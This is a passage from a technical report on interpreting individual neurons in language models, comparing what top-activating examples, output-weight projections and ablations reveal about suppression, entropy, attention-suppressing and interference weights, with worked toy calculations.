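Finding a pattern multiplies the odds that a list came from a neuron rather than a random direction by about 0.98, which is almost no change. The same calculation comparing a neuron's list with a random set of sentences gives 0.80 / 0.14, or almost 6. A coherent list is therefore good evidence that something sorted the sentences by content, but not that a neuron was needed to do it. The samples are small, so a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions is hard to rule out.

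Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same thing in image models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found a partial parallel in a newer language model, Gemma 2 2B. In one version of the SAEs trained on that model, the directions that determine when each feature activates stayed at their random starting values, and training could adjust only the activation threshold and the output side. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 top examples, and about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on a detection test.

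In another version, the output directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. These features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for normal training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that such restricted SAEs still learn thresholds and whichever weights remain free, so they aren't entirely random. The 30% is the closer comparison with BERT's random directions. It is well below 82%, but it is also harder to write a description that predicts activations on new text than to find a pattern in ten sentences.

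### MLP neurons and newer models

In the BERT study, a "neuron" is a coordinate of the last layer's output vector, which is not how the rest of this report uses the word. That vector is closer to the residual stream than to an MLP layer's hidden units. The residual stream has no special axes, so one of its coordinates is not very different from a random direction, and the near tie between 80% and 82% is expected.

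MLP neurons are a separate set of coordinates from BERT's outputs, so they could be special even if the output coordinates aren't. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) supports this for the early layers of Pythia-1B, where a classifier generally detected particular compound words better from the activations of MLP neurons than from random mixtures of them.

This limits what the random directions can tell us about MLP neurons, but an MLP neuron's top examples can still change with the corpus. If the neuron has several meanings, one corpus may lack some of them. The A/B neuron from the earlier section would have only B texts in its top 20 in the original corpus, and only A texts in a corpus without B. Neurons with several meanings are common in at least one large model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a manual check of 50 random neurons in that model,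 which typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at earlier layers of BERT, where they believe the same effect occurs. They suggested repeating the study with other models and with token-level vectors. No one seems to have repeated the four-corpus comparison on the MLP neurons of a language model from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know how often top examples change in such models, though several recent studies provide indirect evidence.

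In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) built 334 directions in the residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B by comparing texts that did and didn't express a concept, so they already knew what each direction meant. For each direction, they found the eight best-matching passages in 10 million tokens of web text and had another model choose the concept from ten options. The model was right 61.4% of the time with these passages, and 95.8% of the time with eight texts written by a model trained to activate the direction.

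In nearly four out of ten cases, then, the top-activating passages in a fairly large corpus failed to identify a concept that the direction was built to represent. The study used only one corpus for this test, so it shows that a corpus's top passages can miss a direction's meaning, but not how much the answer would change with another corpus. Like the BERT study, it tested residual-stream directions, not MLP neurons.

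*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested whether neurons that predict false answers in one subject area also do so in others. In five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, classifiers based on such neurons scored 0.783 on average in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in other areas, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means separating true from false answers perfectly. Classifiers transferred fairly well between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in both directions, but some other pairs of areas scored below 0.5. In those cases, activity that went with false answers in one area went with correct answers in the other. The study didn't examine top examples, but it shows that a neuron's activity can indicate different things in different kinds of text.

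Resampling a single dataset would not reveal this dependence. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 random samples from one set of images and, for each sample, generated a new description of every neuron in an image classifier. This shows whether a description depends on which images were drawn, but the method's guarantee assumes that all the images come from the same distribution. Resampling the Quora questions would probably have kept producing "meanings of songs" for neuron 221.

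### Neurons tied to one next token

The choice of dataset may affect the top examples of some neurons less than others. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that are closely tied to predicting one token. They projected each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary using the token embeddings, and took the highest value as the neuron's score. In GPT-2 Large, they kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers. They then ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile through the model and collected the 20 that activated each neuron most.

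Neo and colleagues give two reasons why their results may not be affected by the illusion. First, neurons tied to one next token are more likely to behave consistently, since they help predict that token whatever the context. Second, the Pile is diverse, combining many smaller datasets, including code, books and academic writing. The 50 sets of top prompts they checked each drew on at least two of these datasets, and the average was more than four.

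They caution that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose, because its top prompts could then all come from one part of the Pile. They also didn't study how these neurons behave at lower activations.

The argument is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly, because they didn't collect a separate list of top examples from each part of the Pile and compare them. It also covers only the 200 neurons they selected, about 0.1% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Large.

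In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 31 promotes the token "number". One attention head activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and another activates it in phrases about identification numbers, such as "passport number". The neuron's top examples would probably be about chart positions in a corpus of music journalism and about documents in a corpus of official forms. The description "promotes 'number'" would be correct for both, because it comes from the output weights, which do not change with the corpus.

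## When does what a neuron responds to differ from what it does?

Even on a single corpus, a neuron's top examples and its output weights can suggest different labels. Sometimes both are right, and sometimes one is wrong.

### A neuron that promotes the word it responds to

In the simplest case, the labels from the examples and the weights agree. Neuron 4737 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B (L28.4737) activates most strongly (13.75) at the line break after the description of an e-book, where the next word is "Reviews". Its other strong activations are also in places where "review" or a similar word normally follows, so the examples suggest the label "'review' is about to come". Projecting its output weights onto the vocabulary gives "review" and "Review", which suggests the label "makes 'review' more likely".

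The weights also explain the agreement. Gerstner and Schütze report a cosine of 0.71 between w_in and w_out, 0.50 between w_gate and w_out, and 0.53 between w_gate and w_in. All three vectors point in roughly the same direction, so evidence for "review" makes the readings along w_gate and w_in positive, and the neuron adds more of that evidence. The researchers did not ablate the neuron, so the agreement is only between examples and weights. They also looked for a clear case. Only 21 enrichment neurons in the model strongly affect a small set of tokens, and they picked one with especially high kurtosis.

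In other neurons, what the neuron responds to is less closely related to what it does. L29.10900 activates most strongly on "hat" in a sentence about how social media tools "come and go at the drop of a hat", but its output weights promote "these". Gerstner and Schütze point out that the sentence describes the present, so "these days" would be a plausible continuation. The input weights support this reading, because they detect predictions such as "today" and "nowadays". But someone who saw only the top examples would be unlikely to guess "these".

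### Suppression neurons

The output weights of a suppression neuron lower the logits of a coherent set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons in GPT-2 medium fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it doesn't. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely often fires just before a year such as "1970".

The researchers think these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. This could help the model. For example, suppose that 100 out of 20,000 token positions come just before a year, and that the neuron fires at 60 of them and at 100 of the other 19,900. It is about 120 times as likely to fire before a year as elsewhere, but because years are rare, only 60 of its 160 firings (37.5%) come before one.

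Suppose also that earlier layers have given "year" a probability of 60% at all 160 positions. This is too high, and lowering the "year" logit by 0.92 corrects it to 37.5%. The loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, counting only "year" and "not a year" as outcomes:

| What came next | Positions | Loss without the neuron | Loss with the neuron |
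|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 60 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Something else | 100 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Average | 160 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The neuron improves the prediction on average but makes it worse whenever a year comes next. If a year came next in every one of its top examples, they would show only cases where the neuron makes the prediction worse.

GPT-2 medium has many prediction neurons and many suppression neurons for the same sets of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence for an ensemble hypothesis, in which each neuron's activation is a rough estimate of, for example, whether a year comes next. Under this hypothesis, the errors of these estimates are partly independent, so the combined estimate is more reliable than any single neuron's. It is also better calibrated, meaning that predictions made with a probability of 60% come true closer to 60% of the time.

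Averaging can explain why the model has several neurons of one kind, since the average of four estimates with independent errors has half the typical error of a single estimate. It doesn't explain why some neurons push the logit down. Suppose two prediction neurons each add one unit of true evidence plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Together they add 2 units of evidence with an error of 1.41. Subtracting half of a third estimate of the same kind leaves 1.5 units of evidence with an error of 1.5, which lowers the ratio of evidence to error from 1.41 to 1.

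To improve the estimate, a suppression neuron would have to respond to something the prediction neurons miss, such as signs that a place could follow "born in", or to the excess confidence itself. The second option is possible because most suppression neurons are in later layers than the prediction neurons and can respond to their output. Gurnee and colleagues support the hypothesis with activations and weights, but not with an ablation of the suppression neurons.

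### Entropy neurons

The two labels for a suppression neuron name the same tokens, but for neuron L23.945, in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, the vocabulary projection shows almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues noticed this neuron because its weights are the 15th largest in the model, yet its effects on the logits vary less from token to token than those of any other neuron. This is odd because training penalised large weights, so a neuron would normally keep them only if they reduced the loss. The neuron also can't act through later layers, since only the final normalisation and the unembedding lie between it and the logits.

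The explanation lies in the normalisation. With the learned scale included in the unembedding matrix W_U, and leaving out constants, the logits are:

logits = W_U (x − mean of x) / s

Here x is the residual stream after the last layer and s is the standard deviation of its entries. Suppose the neuron writes a vector that W_U turns into almost zero for every token. The top of the fraction stays the same, but s changes. If the written vector has entries with standard deviation t and is uncorrelated with the rest of the stream, then:

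new s = √(s² + t²)

Every logit shrinks by the same factor, s / √(s² + t²). The order of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities move closer together. Raising the temperature when generating text has the same effect, because it also divides all logits by one number.

Take s = 3 and t = 4, which makes the new s equal to 5:

| Token | Before dividing by s | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
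|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "year" | 15 | 5 | 91.8% | 3 | 78.6% |
| "name" | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5% | 1.5 | 17.5% |
| "colour" | 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 3.9% |

The entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.30 to 0.62. The neuron raises the loss from 0.09 to 0.24 when "year" is correct and lowers it from 5.09 to 3.24 when "colour" is correct. If one of these two always comes next, the neuron reduces the average loss as long as "colour" is correct more than about 8% of the time.

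Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea by fixing the activation of L23.945 at various values. They did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Larger values of L23.945 sharply increased s and the entropy but barely changed the rank of the correct token. The loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough.

They also found a partner, L22.2882, whose output weights point almost the opposite way (cosine −0.886). Raising its activation reduced both s and the entropy. This can happen if the stream already contains a large component along the shared direction, because writing the opposite vector cancels part of it. In the example above, a second neuron that cancelled the write would bring s back from 5 to 3.

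The researchers caution that fixing an activation at a chosen value shows what the neuron can do, but not that the model uses it this way on ordinary text. They also found that raising the activation of L23.945 sometimes lowered the entropy, possibly because the stream already contained the opposite vector, in which case the neuron would reduce s.

### Direct and total effects

A follow-up study measured how much of an entropy neuron's effect passes through the normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, set one neuron at a time to its average activation and compared two quantities:

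- The total effect is the average size of the change in the loss, ignoring its sign.
- The direct effect is the same average, but with s kept at its value from before the ablation.

The share that passes through the normalisation is then:

share = 1 − (direct effect / total effect)

In the toy example, the direct effect is zero because W_U maps the neuron's output to zero, so the share is 100%. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

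They also explained how a large vector can leave the logits nearly unchanged. A singular value decomposition of W_U orders the directions in the residual stream by how much W_U scales them. GPT-2 Small has 768 directions, and the scaling drops close to zero at around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to the last dozen or so, which Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space.

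About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passes through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. The researchers suspect that training choices partly explain this difference. When they compared two versions of a small Pythia model, the effective null space was clearer in the one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

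Stolfo and colleagues also tested what one of these neurons, L11.2378 in GPT-2 Small, does on ordinary text by reducing its activation to the average whenever it was above average. This slightly improved predictions that were already right, but made the loss much higher where the model was confident and wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron had reduced the loss from that mistake.

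The same neuron, L11.2378, responds to repeated text. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each immediately repeated. In the second copy, the model can predict the next token from the first, so its loss and entropy fall. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, the entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%.

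They traced the neuron's activation to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. When they forced one of these heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activation dropped substantially. Doing the same to three heads brought the activation close to its level in the first copy.

A reader who saw only passages like these would reasonably label the neuron "repeated text", but it lowers the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. The vocabulary projection would miss this effect because it treats the normalisation as a fixed rescaling. Other ways of reading the weights do find such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for large weights with little effect on the logits, and Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the effective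 null space. Neither method shows when the neuron fires.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe a neuron whose vocabulary projection has a clear pattern but is easy to misinterpret. L23.417 in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Ablation showed that the neuron brings the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text, although one would expect the opposite from the projection. Their explanation is that the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. If a token has a frequency of 6% and the model gives it 8%, lowering its logit brings the prediction closer to the true frequency. The projection correctly shows how the neuron changes the logits, but the neuron's effect also depends on what the model would have predicted without it.

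### Neurons that turn down an attention head

A neuron can also turn down an attention head in a later layer by drawing the head's attention to the marker at the start of the text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons with the score described earlier, (W_Q w_out) · k_start, after rescaling each neuron's output weights to length 1. A negative score suggests that the neuron turns the head up instead.

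For head 0 in layer 5 (L5.H0), the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 was L4.3594. Suppose a head can attend to the marker and two words, and the matches between the head's query and their keys are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives the marker 66.5% of the attention and the words 24.5% and 9.0%. If such a neuron raises the marker's match from 2 to 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the marker gets 93.6% and the words 4.7% and 1.7%. The words' combined share falls from 33.5% to 6.4%, but the first word still gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the second. Because the marker contributes very little to the head's output, that output is about a fifth as strong, with nearly the same content.

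The researchers tested L4.3594 with a path ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution from the input of only one component, in this case the attention head L5.H0 at the current token. They used tokens from the second half of each text to avoid the effects of very short contexts. Without the neuron's positive activations, the head attended less to the marker and produced a larger output.

This confirms the effect the weights predicted, and Gurnee and colleagues show five more neurons that strengthen or weaken heads' output. But a path ablation to one head doesn't measure how much the next-token prediction changes, because that depends on what the head would otherwise have added. Top examples could show where L4.3594 fires, but not that it acts on this head.

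A neuron can also combine this role with a direct effect on the logits. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found 21 neurons that had a high score for at least one head under a stricter version of the score. Most of them also counted as partition neurons, which raise the logits of about half the vocabulary and lower the rest. Projecting one of these neurons onto the vocabulary would show its direct effect on the logits but not its effect through the head.

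### The "again" neuron

L31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, is harder to describe because its effect depends on the signs of its two readings. Gerstner and Schütze class it as a depletion neuron. Its output weights (w_out) point away from "again", so a positive activation makes "again" less likely and a negative activation makes it more likely. Its w_in points towards "again" (cosine of −0.85 with w_out), and its w_gate points away from it (cosine of 0.72 with w_out).

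Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, an online tool for studying gated neurons, sorted the neuron's activations on 20 million tokens by the signs of both readings. The tool flips the signs of w_in and w_out for this neuron, so the table translates its results back:

| w_gate reading | w_in reading | Activation | What tends to come next | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Up to 5.12 | "meanwhile", "instead", "later" | Less likely |
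| Positive | Negative | Down to −3.48 | No clear pattern | More likely |
| Negative | Positive | Down to −1.58 | Often "again" | More likely |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | No clear pattern | Less likely |

Both readings are positive on 67.7% of tokens, far more than one would expect from the weights. The cosine between w_gate and w_in is −0.72, an angle of about 136°. If the stream pointed in random directions, the two readings would have the same sign about 25% of the time, and both would be positive about 12% of the time. The stream doesn't point in random directions, so the angle between two weight vectors is a poor guide to how often their readings have the same sign.

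The neuron's strongest positive activations are mostly on punctuation. One example is the full stop after a sentence about someone jumping off a roof, where the next word is "Meanwhile". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron keeps the model from predicting "again" in place of similar adverbs.

The weights offer a further clue to why these examples aren't about "again". Shabalin and Piotrowski show that when a gated neuron is strongly active, a positive activation depends mainly on the direction w_in + w_gate and a negative one on w_in − w_gate. If the two vectors have the same length, these directions are at right angles:

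(w_in + w_gate) · (w_in − w_gate) = |w_in|² − |w_gate|² = 0

In L31.9634, w_in points towards "again" and w_gate points away from it, so "again" largely cancels out in their sum. If the two vectors have equal lengths, the cosines above imply that w_in + w_gate has a cosine of only about −0.18 with w_out, compared with about −0.85 for w_in − w_gate. The strongest positive activations therefore depend mostly on whatever the two input vectors share besides "again".

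### Why the strongest negative examples look random

The texts with the strongest negative activations should then be closely related to "again", but they don't appear to be. The strongest is on "door", where the next word is "often", and the second strongest is on the last part of "volcanoes", where the next word is "body".

Gerstner and Schütze explain this with superposition, which makes the directions of unrelated concepts overlap. After "door", the stream may point away from "again" by accident. If the gate reading is 3 and the w_in reading is −1, for example, the activation is about −2.86. Since w_out points away from "again", the neuron adds to the "again" direction and reduces the accidental component. On this account, the top negative examples have no common topic because they share only this accidental component.

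The hypothesis fits the weights, but the researchers did not test it by ablation. It also isn't obvious how the correction helps the model, since "again" is very unlikely after "door" with or without it. The correction could help if the accidental component also lowered the logits of other tokens that do make sense there.

The weaker negative activations are easier to interpret. They often occur on "once", where "again" is the correct next word or a plausible one. Earlier layers have already written some evidence for "again", which makes the w_in reading positive and the w_gate reading slightly negative. The activation is therefore weakly negative and makes "again" more likely, so in these texts the neuron strengthens what it detects even though it is in the depletion class.

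### What a list of positive activations would hide

A tool that showed only the highest activations of L31.9634 would show the "Meanwhile" examples and omit every text in which the neuron raises "again". Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change what the neuron does, but the tool would then show "door" and "volcanoes" instead.

Showing both ends of the range would fix this problem but would still miss the "once" examples. Their activations go no lower than −1.58, and a list of the most negative values would consist of texts closer to −3.48. These examples are not rare, since 17.3% of tokens have the same combination of signs. Gerstner and Schütze found them only because the tool keeps 16 examples for each of the four combinations.

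*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) gives causal evidence that negative values also matter in other neurons. In a selected group of neurons, flipping the sign of the negative activations did more damage than setting either the negative or the positive activations to zero. A flip keeps the size of each activation and barely changes the normalisation, so the damage must come mainly from the sign. A list of high activations would not include these negative values.

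### Contradictions and answers to different questions

Two descriptions of a neuron contradict each other only if they answer the same question differently. "Fires before years" and "makes years less likely" can both be true of a suppression neuron, as with the toy "year" neuron, because the first describes when it fires and the second describes its effect. An experiment could still refute the further claim that the neuron improves the model's calibration, because that claim is about how the neuron's effect relates to when it fires. "Repeated text" and "less confident" are compatible in the same way.

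Fixing the activation of L23.945 changes the output a great deal, which contradicts any conclusion from the vocabulary projection that the neuron hardly affects the output. The intervention is the better evidence because it includes the normalisation. For L31.9634, the recorded activations and the angle between the input weights lead to different conclusions about how often the two readings have the same sign. The recorded activations are the better evidence because the question is about what happens on real text.

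A description can also be accurate for some texts but wrong as a general claim. "Makes 'again' less likely" is correct for L31.9634 after the sentence about the roof but incorrect after "once". Which description matters more depends on how much the neuron changes the model's predictions in each kind of text, which can't be determined from the sizes of its activations alone. A weak push towards "again" after "once", where the word is already fairly likely, could change the prediction more than a strong push after "door".

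## When do weights suggest effects that the running model does not show?

A vocabulary projection gives a number for every token, even if the neuron never fires where that token could come next. The numbers are exact, but they describe possible effects, and the running model may never produce the largest ones.

### What chance produces

Every vector has a highest-scoring token, so a researcher has to know how high the top score would be by chance. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the vocabulary contains 128,000 tokens whose vectors point in random directions. The cosine between a random vector and any one of these tokens has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, which is 1/64. The highest of 128,000 such values is usually about 4.4 standard deviations above the average:

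best cosine ≈ 4.4 × 1/64 ≈ 0.07

The tenth-highest cosine is still about 0.06. If a neuron's output weights have a cosine of only 0.07 with their top token, the match is no closer than a random vector's match with its own top token. Someone who searches 400,000 neurons for the closest match with any token needs a higher threshold, because the best match among that many random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.10.

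In a real model, related tokens can have similar vectors, so a list produced by chance can look meaningful. Suppose the vectors for "review" and "Review" have a cosine of 0.8. If a random vector's top token is "review", then "Review" has roughly a one in three chance of also being in the top ten, and a reader would see a theme. A better baseline is to multiply random vectors by the model's unembedding matrix and mix the resulting token lists with the neurons' lists before anyone judges them.

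In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues made a similar check on a prize-winning paper about how language models arrange concepts in their embedding space. They got similar results from random directions, which undermines the original paper's conclusions.

### Effects that later layers change

A list that clearly beats the random baseline can still be wrong about the neuron's effect on the output. The projection covers only the direct path to the logits, and a direction may not mean the same thing in early layers as it does at the end of the model.

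Take a stream with two dimensions, where the first becomes the logit of "year" and the second becomes the logit of "name". An early neuron writes (0, 1), so its projection shows that it raises "name" by 1. A later ReLU neuron reads the second dimension and has these weights:

w_in = (0, 1), w_out = (2, −1)

If the later neuron is already active, the early neuron's write raises its activation by 1, which adds (2, −1) to the stream. The total change is (0, 1) + (2, −1) = (2, 0), so the early neuron has raised "year" by 2 and left "name" unchanged.

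Anthropic's Jacobian lens takes later layers into account. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how a small change in one vector changes another, in this case how a change to the stream at one layer changes the stream at the end. The lens averages these matrices over many token positions. Researchers built it to read the stream, but the same multiplication works for a neuron's output weights:

logit effects ≈ W_U J w_out

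Here J is the average Jacobian for the neuron's layer. If the later neuron in the example is active at half of all positions, the early neuron's average effect is (1, 0.5). Where the later neuron is active, this average is closer to the actual effect than (0, 1) is, but it doesn't match the actual effect at any position.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. All such lenses require running the model on text, so they lose the main convenience of reading weights. A single matrix also can't capture the rescaling by which entropy neurons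 act.

### Interference weights in toy models

A large weight can also have no effect because the two features it connects never occur together. Superposition is one likely source of such weights, because when features overlap, the connections between them overlap too.

Suppose a layer must copy five features through a two-dimensional stream. The features lie around a circle, 72° apart, and the layer reads and writes each one along its own direction. The weight from one feature to another is then the cosine of the angle between them. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 to each of the two features on the far side. Copying requires only the weights of 1, and the others exist because five directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions.

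If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its neighbours each receive 0.31. A bias of −0.31 cancels this, and ReLU removes the negative values, so only feature 1 appears active, at 0.69. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, each receives 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, and ReLU sets both to 0. The weight of −0.81 between them does no harm as long as they never occur together.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained networks of this kind:

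output = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Here x is the list of features, W squeezes them into fewer dimensions, and WᵀW contains the resulting weights between features. The researchers consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, it is whatever separates the model's weights from the ideal ones:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

Under the second definition, a whole weight is real if removing it makes the loss worse, and interference otherwise. The two definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7, the interference is −0.3 under the first definition, but the whole weight is real under the second because removing it makes the loss worse.

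In one experiment, researchers trained two networks from different random seeds, each storing 100 features in 20 dimensions, and compared their weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In that simple case, training a model twice helps to distinguish real weights from interference weights.

In a harder case, the network had to represent 128 features in 16 dimensions and learn connections between different features instead of copying each one. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues had seen a similar overlap in a small language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text.

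Testing every weight's effect on the loss would take too much computation in a large model, so the researchers also tried substitutes that need less, such as a weight's size, its average effect, and how often it has any effect. These substitutes looked much more promising when the researchers measured how much of the total benefit the chosen weights recovered, rather than how many of the real weights were among them. The note is informal, and its authors express low confidence in all of its claims.

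### An interference weight in a language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text, with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, because neurons tend to be polysemantic. They then multiplied the matrices along each path to get about 331 million "virtual weights", which directly connect tokens, positions, features and logits. That is more than a hundred times the number of parameters. A neuron's vocabulary projection is also a list of virtual weights, one from the neuron to each logit.

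In one text containing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction, and each gives its top score to a different wrong token. The top token is "Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and its position, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model predicts "E" because that token scores fairly high on all three paths.

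The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

To find such cases systematically, the researchers use two measurements. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w that leads to a token's logit, it is:

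effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p(1 − p)]

Here s is how active the source is, and p is the probability the model gives to the token. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

Made-up numbers for two weights from "IN" show how these differ from the size of the weight. The averages cover only positions where the current token is "IN", so s is 1:

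| Weight to | Size | Probability from the model | How often the token comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "E" | 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| "utions" | 2 | 0.01% | Never | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |

The weight to "utions" is twice as large but 400 times less effective, because p(1 − p) is tiny for a token that is never plausible. But effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight improves the predictions. If "E" came next only 10% of the time and the model still gave it a probability of 20%, the weight to "E" would be just as effective, but its helpfulness would be −0.035.

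In the actual model, the weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also upper-case continuations.

### When large weights mislead and when they don't

Large virtual weights are sometimes the right ones to read. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has large, helpful weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting the weights by effectiveness barely changes the list.

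One feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. These weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but other harmful weights remain mixed with the helpful ones.

Input weights can be just as misleading. One feature activates strongly only on line breaks, and its top 50 examples are all in repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests it responds to how far into the text a token is. The weight from the line-break token ranks far lower, and some other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights.

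Turner and colleagues ran the model and found that position also reaches the feature through attention. The two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Attention to earlier code, such as the word "public", provides most of the positive input on both line breaks and other whitespace, but the negative weights keep the feature off on the other whitespace. The largest weights gave a bad description of when this feature fires, although the top examples gave a good one.

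### What happened when the researchers removed weights

The researchers removed virtual weights from the model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Without any removals, the loss was about 3.38:

| Share of virtual weights kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage for the same number of removals. This is strong evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance in this model.

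Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each group had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. In a larger random sample, the combined harm from harmful weights was about one thirteenth of the combined benefit from helpful ones.

But the model was still hard for people to read after interference was removed. About 48% of the weights in the larger sample had positive average helpfulness. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better way of ranking the weights would not help much, and that progress requires different units.

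The study has other limits. The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of the interference. Helpfulness measures the effect of removing one weight at a time, and these effects may not add up when many weights are removed together. Changing a single parameter in the original model also cannot delete the "utions" weight, because each virtual weight is a product of shared matrices.

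Evidence from large models is weaker. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team had earlier found many virtual weights whose source and target features were never active together across millions of tokens, but it did not show that these weights were interference. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main long-term aim was to understand models' mechanisms fully, now focuses more on research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

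The effectiveness formula is easier to apply to a neuron's effects on the logits. The neuron's activation replaces s, and one pass over a corpus gives the average for every token. The result is a vocabulary projection that gives less weight to tokens that are never plausible when the neuron fires, though it still covers only the neuron's direct path to the logits.

### Can activations alone reveal the model's units?

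Activations have the opposite problem, because they can suggest units that the model doesn't use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that methods which study each layer's activations in isolation tend to find "features of the activations, not features of the model". The argument applies to both SAEs and single neurons.

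One of its examples is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", but two would be active for every object. Training rewards fewer active features, so the SAE learns "blue square", "red square" and so on, with only one active at a time. Each feature would have perfectly coherent top examples, although no later layer reads any of these combinations as a unit.

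Another example is a model whose two inputs, x and y, always lie on a complicated curve. The model treats the inputs as independent and does not use the curve. Its activations still contain the curve because they are computed from the inputs, so a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the model has learned the curve.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes the related point that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations.

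Heap and colleagues found high-scoring SAE features in a model with random weights. This supports part of the argument, since such features must come from the data and the architecture. However, a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* cautions that the scoring procedure explains part of the result.

The examples show that activations alone can be consistent with several sets of units, but not how often this happens in real models. In the comments, those defending the post agreed that the argument was not conclusive. The argument also doesn't rule out methods that start from activations and then test effects. With the coloured shapes, a researcher could change only the colour part of the stream and check whether later layers still treat the shape as before. That experiment would favour separate units for colour and shape, but it uses the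 rest of the model as well as the activations.

### Do weights mean anything without the inputs?

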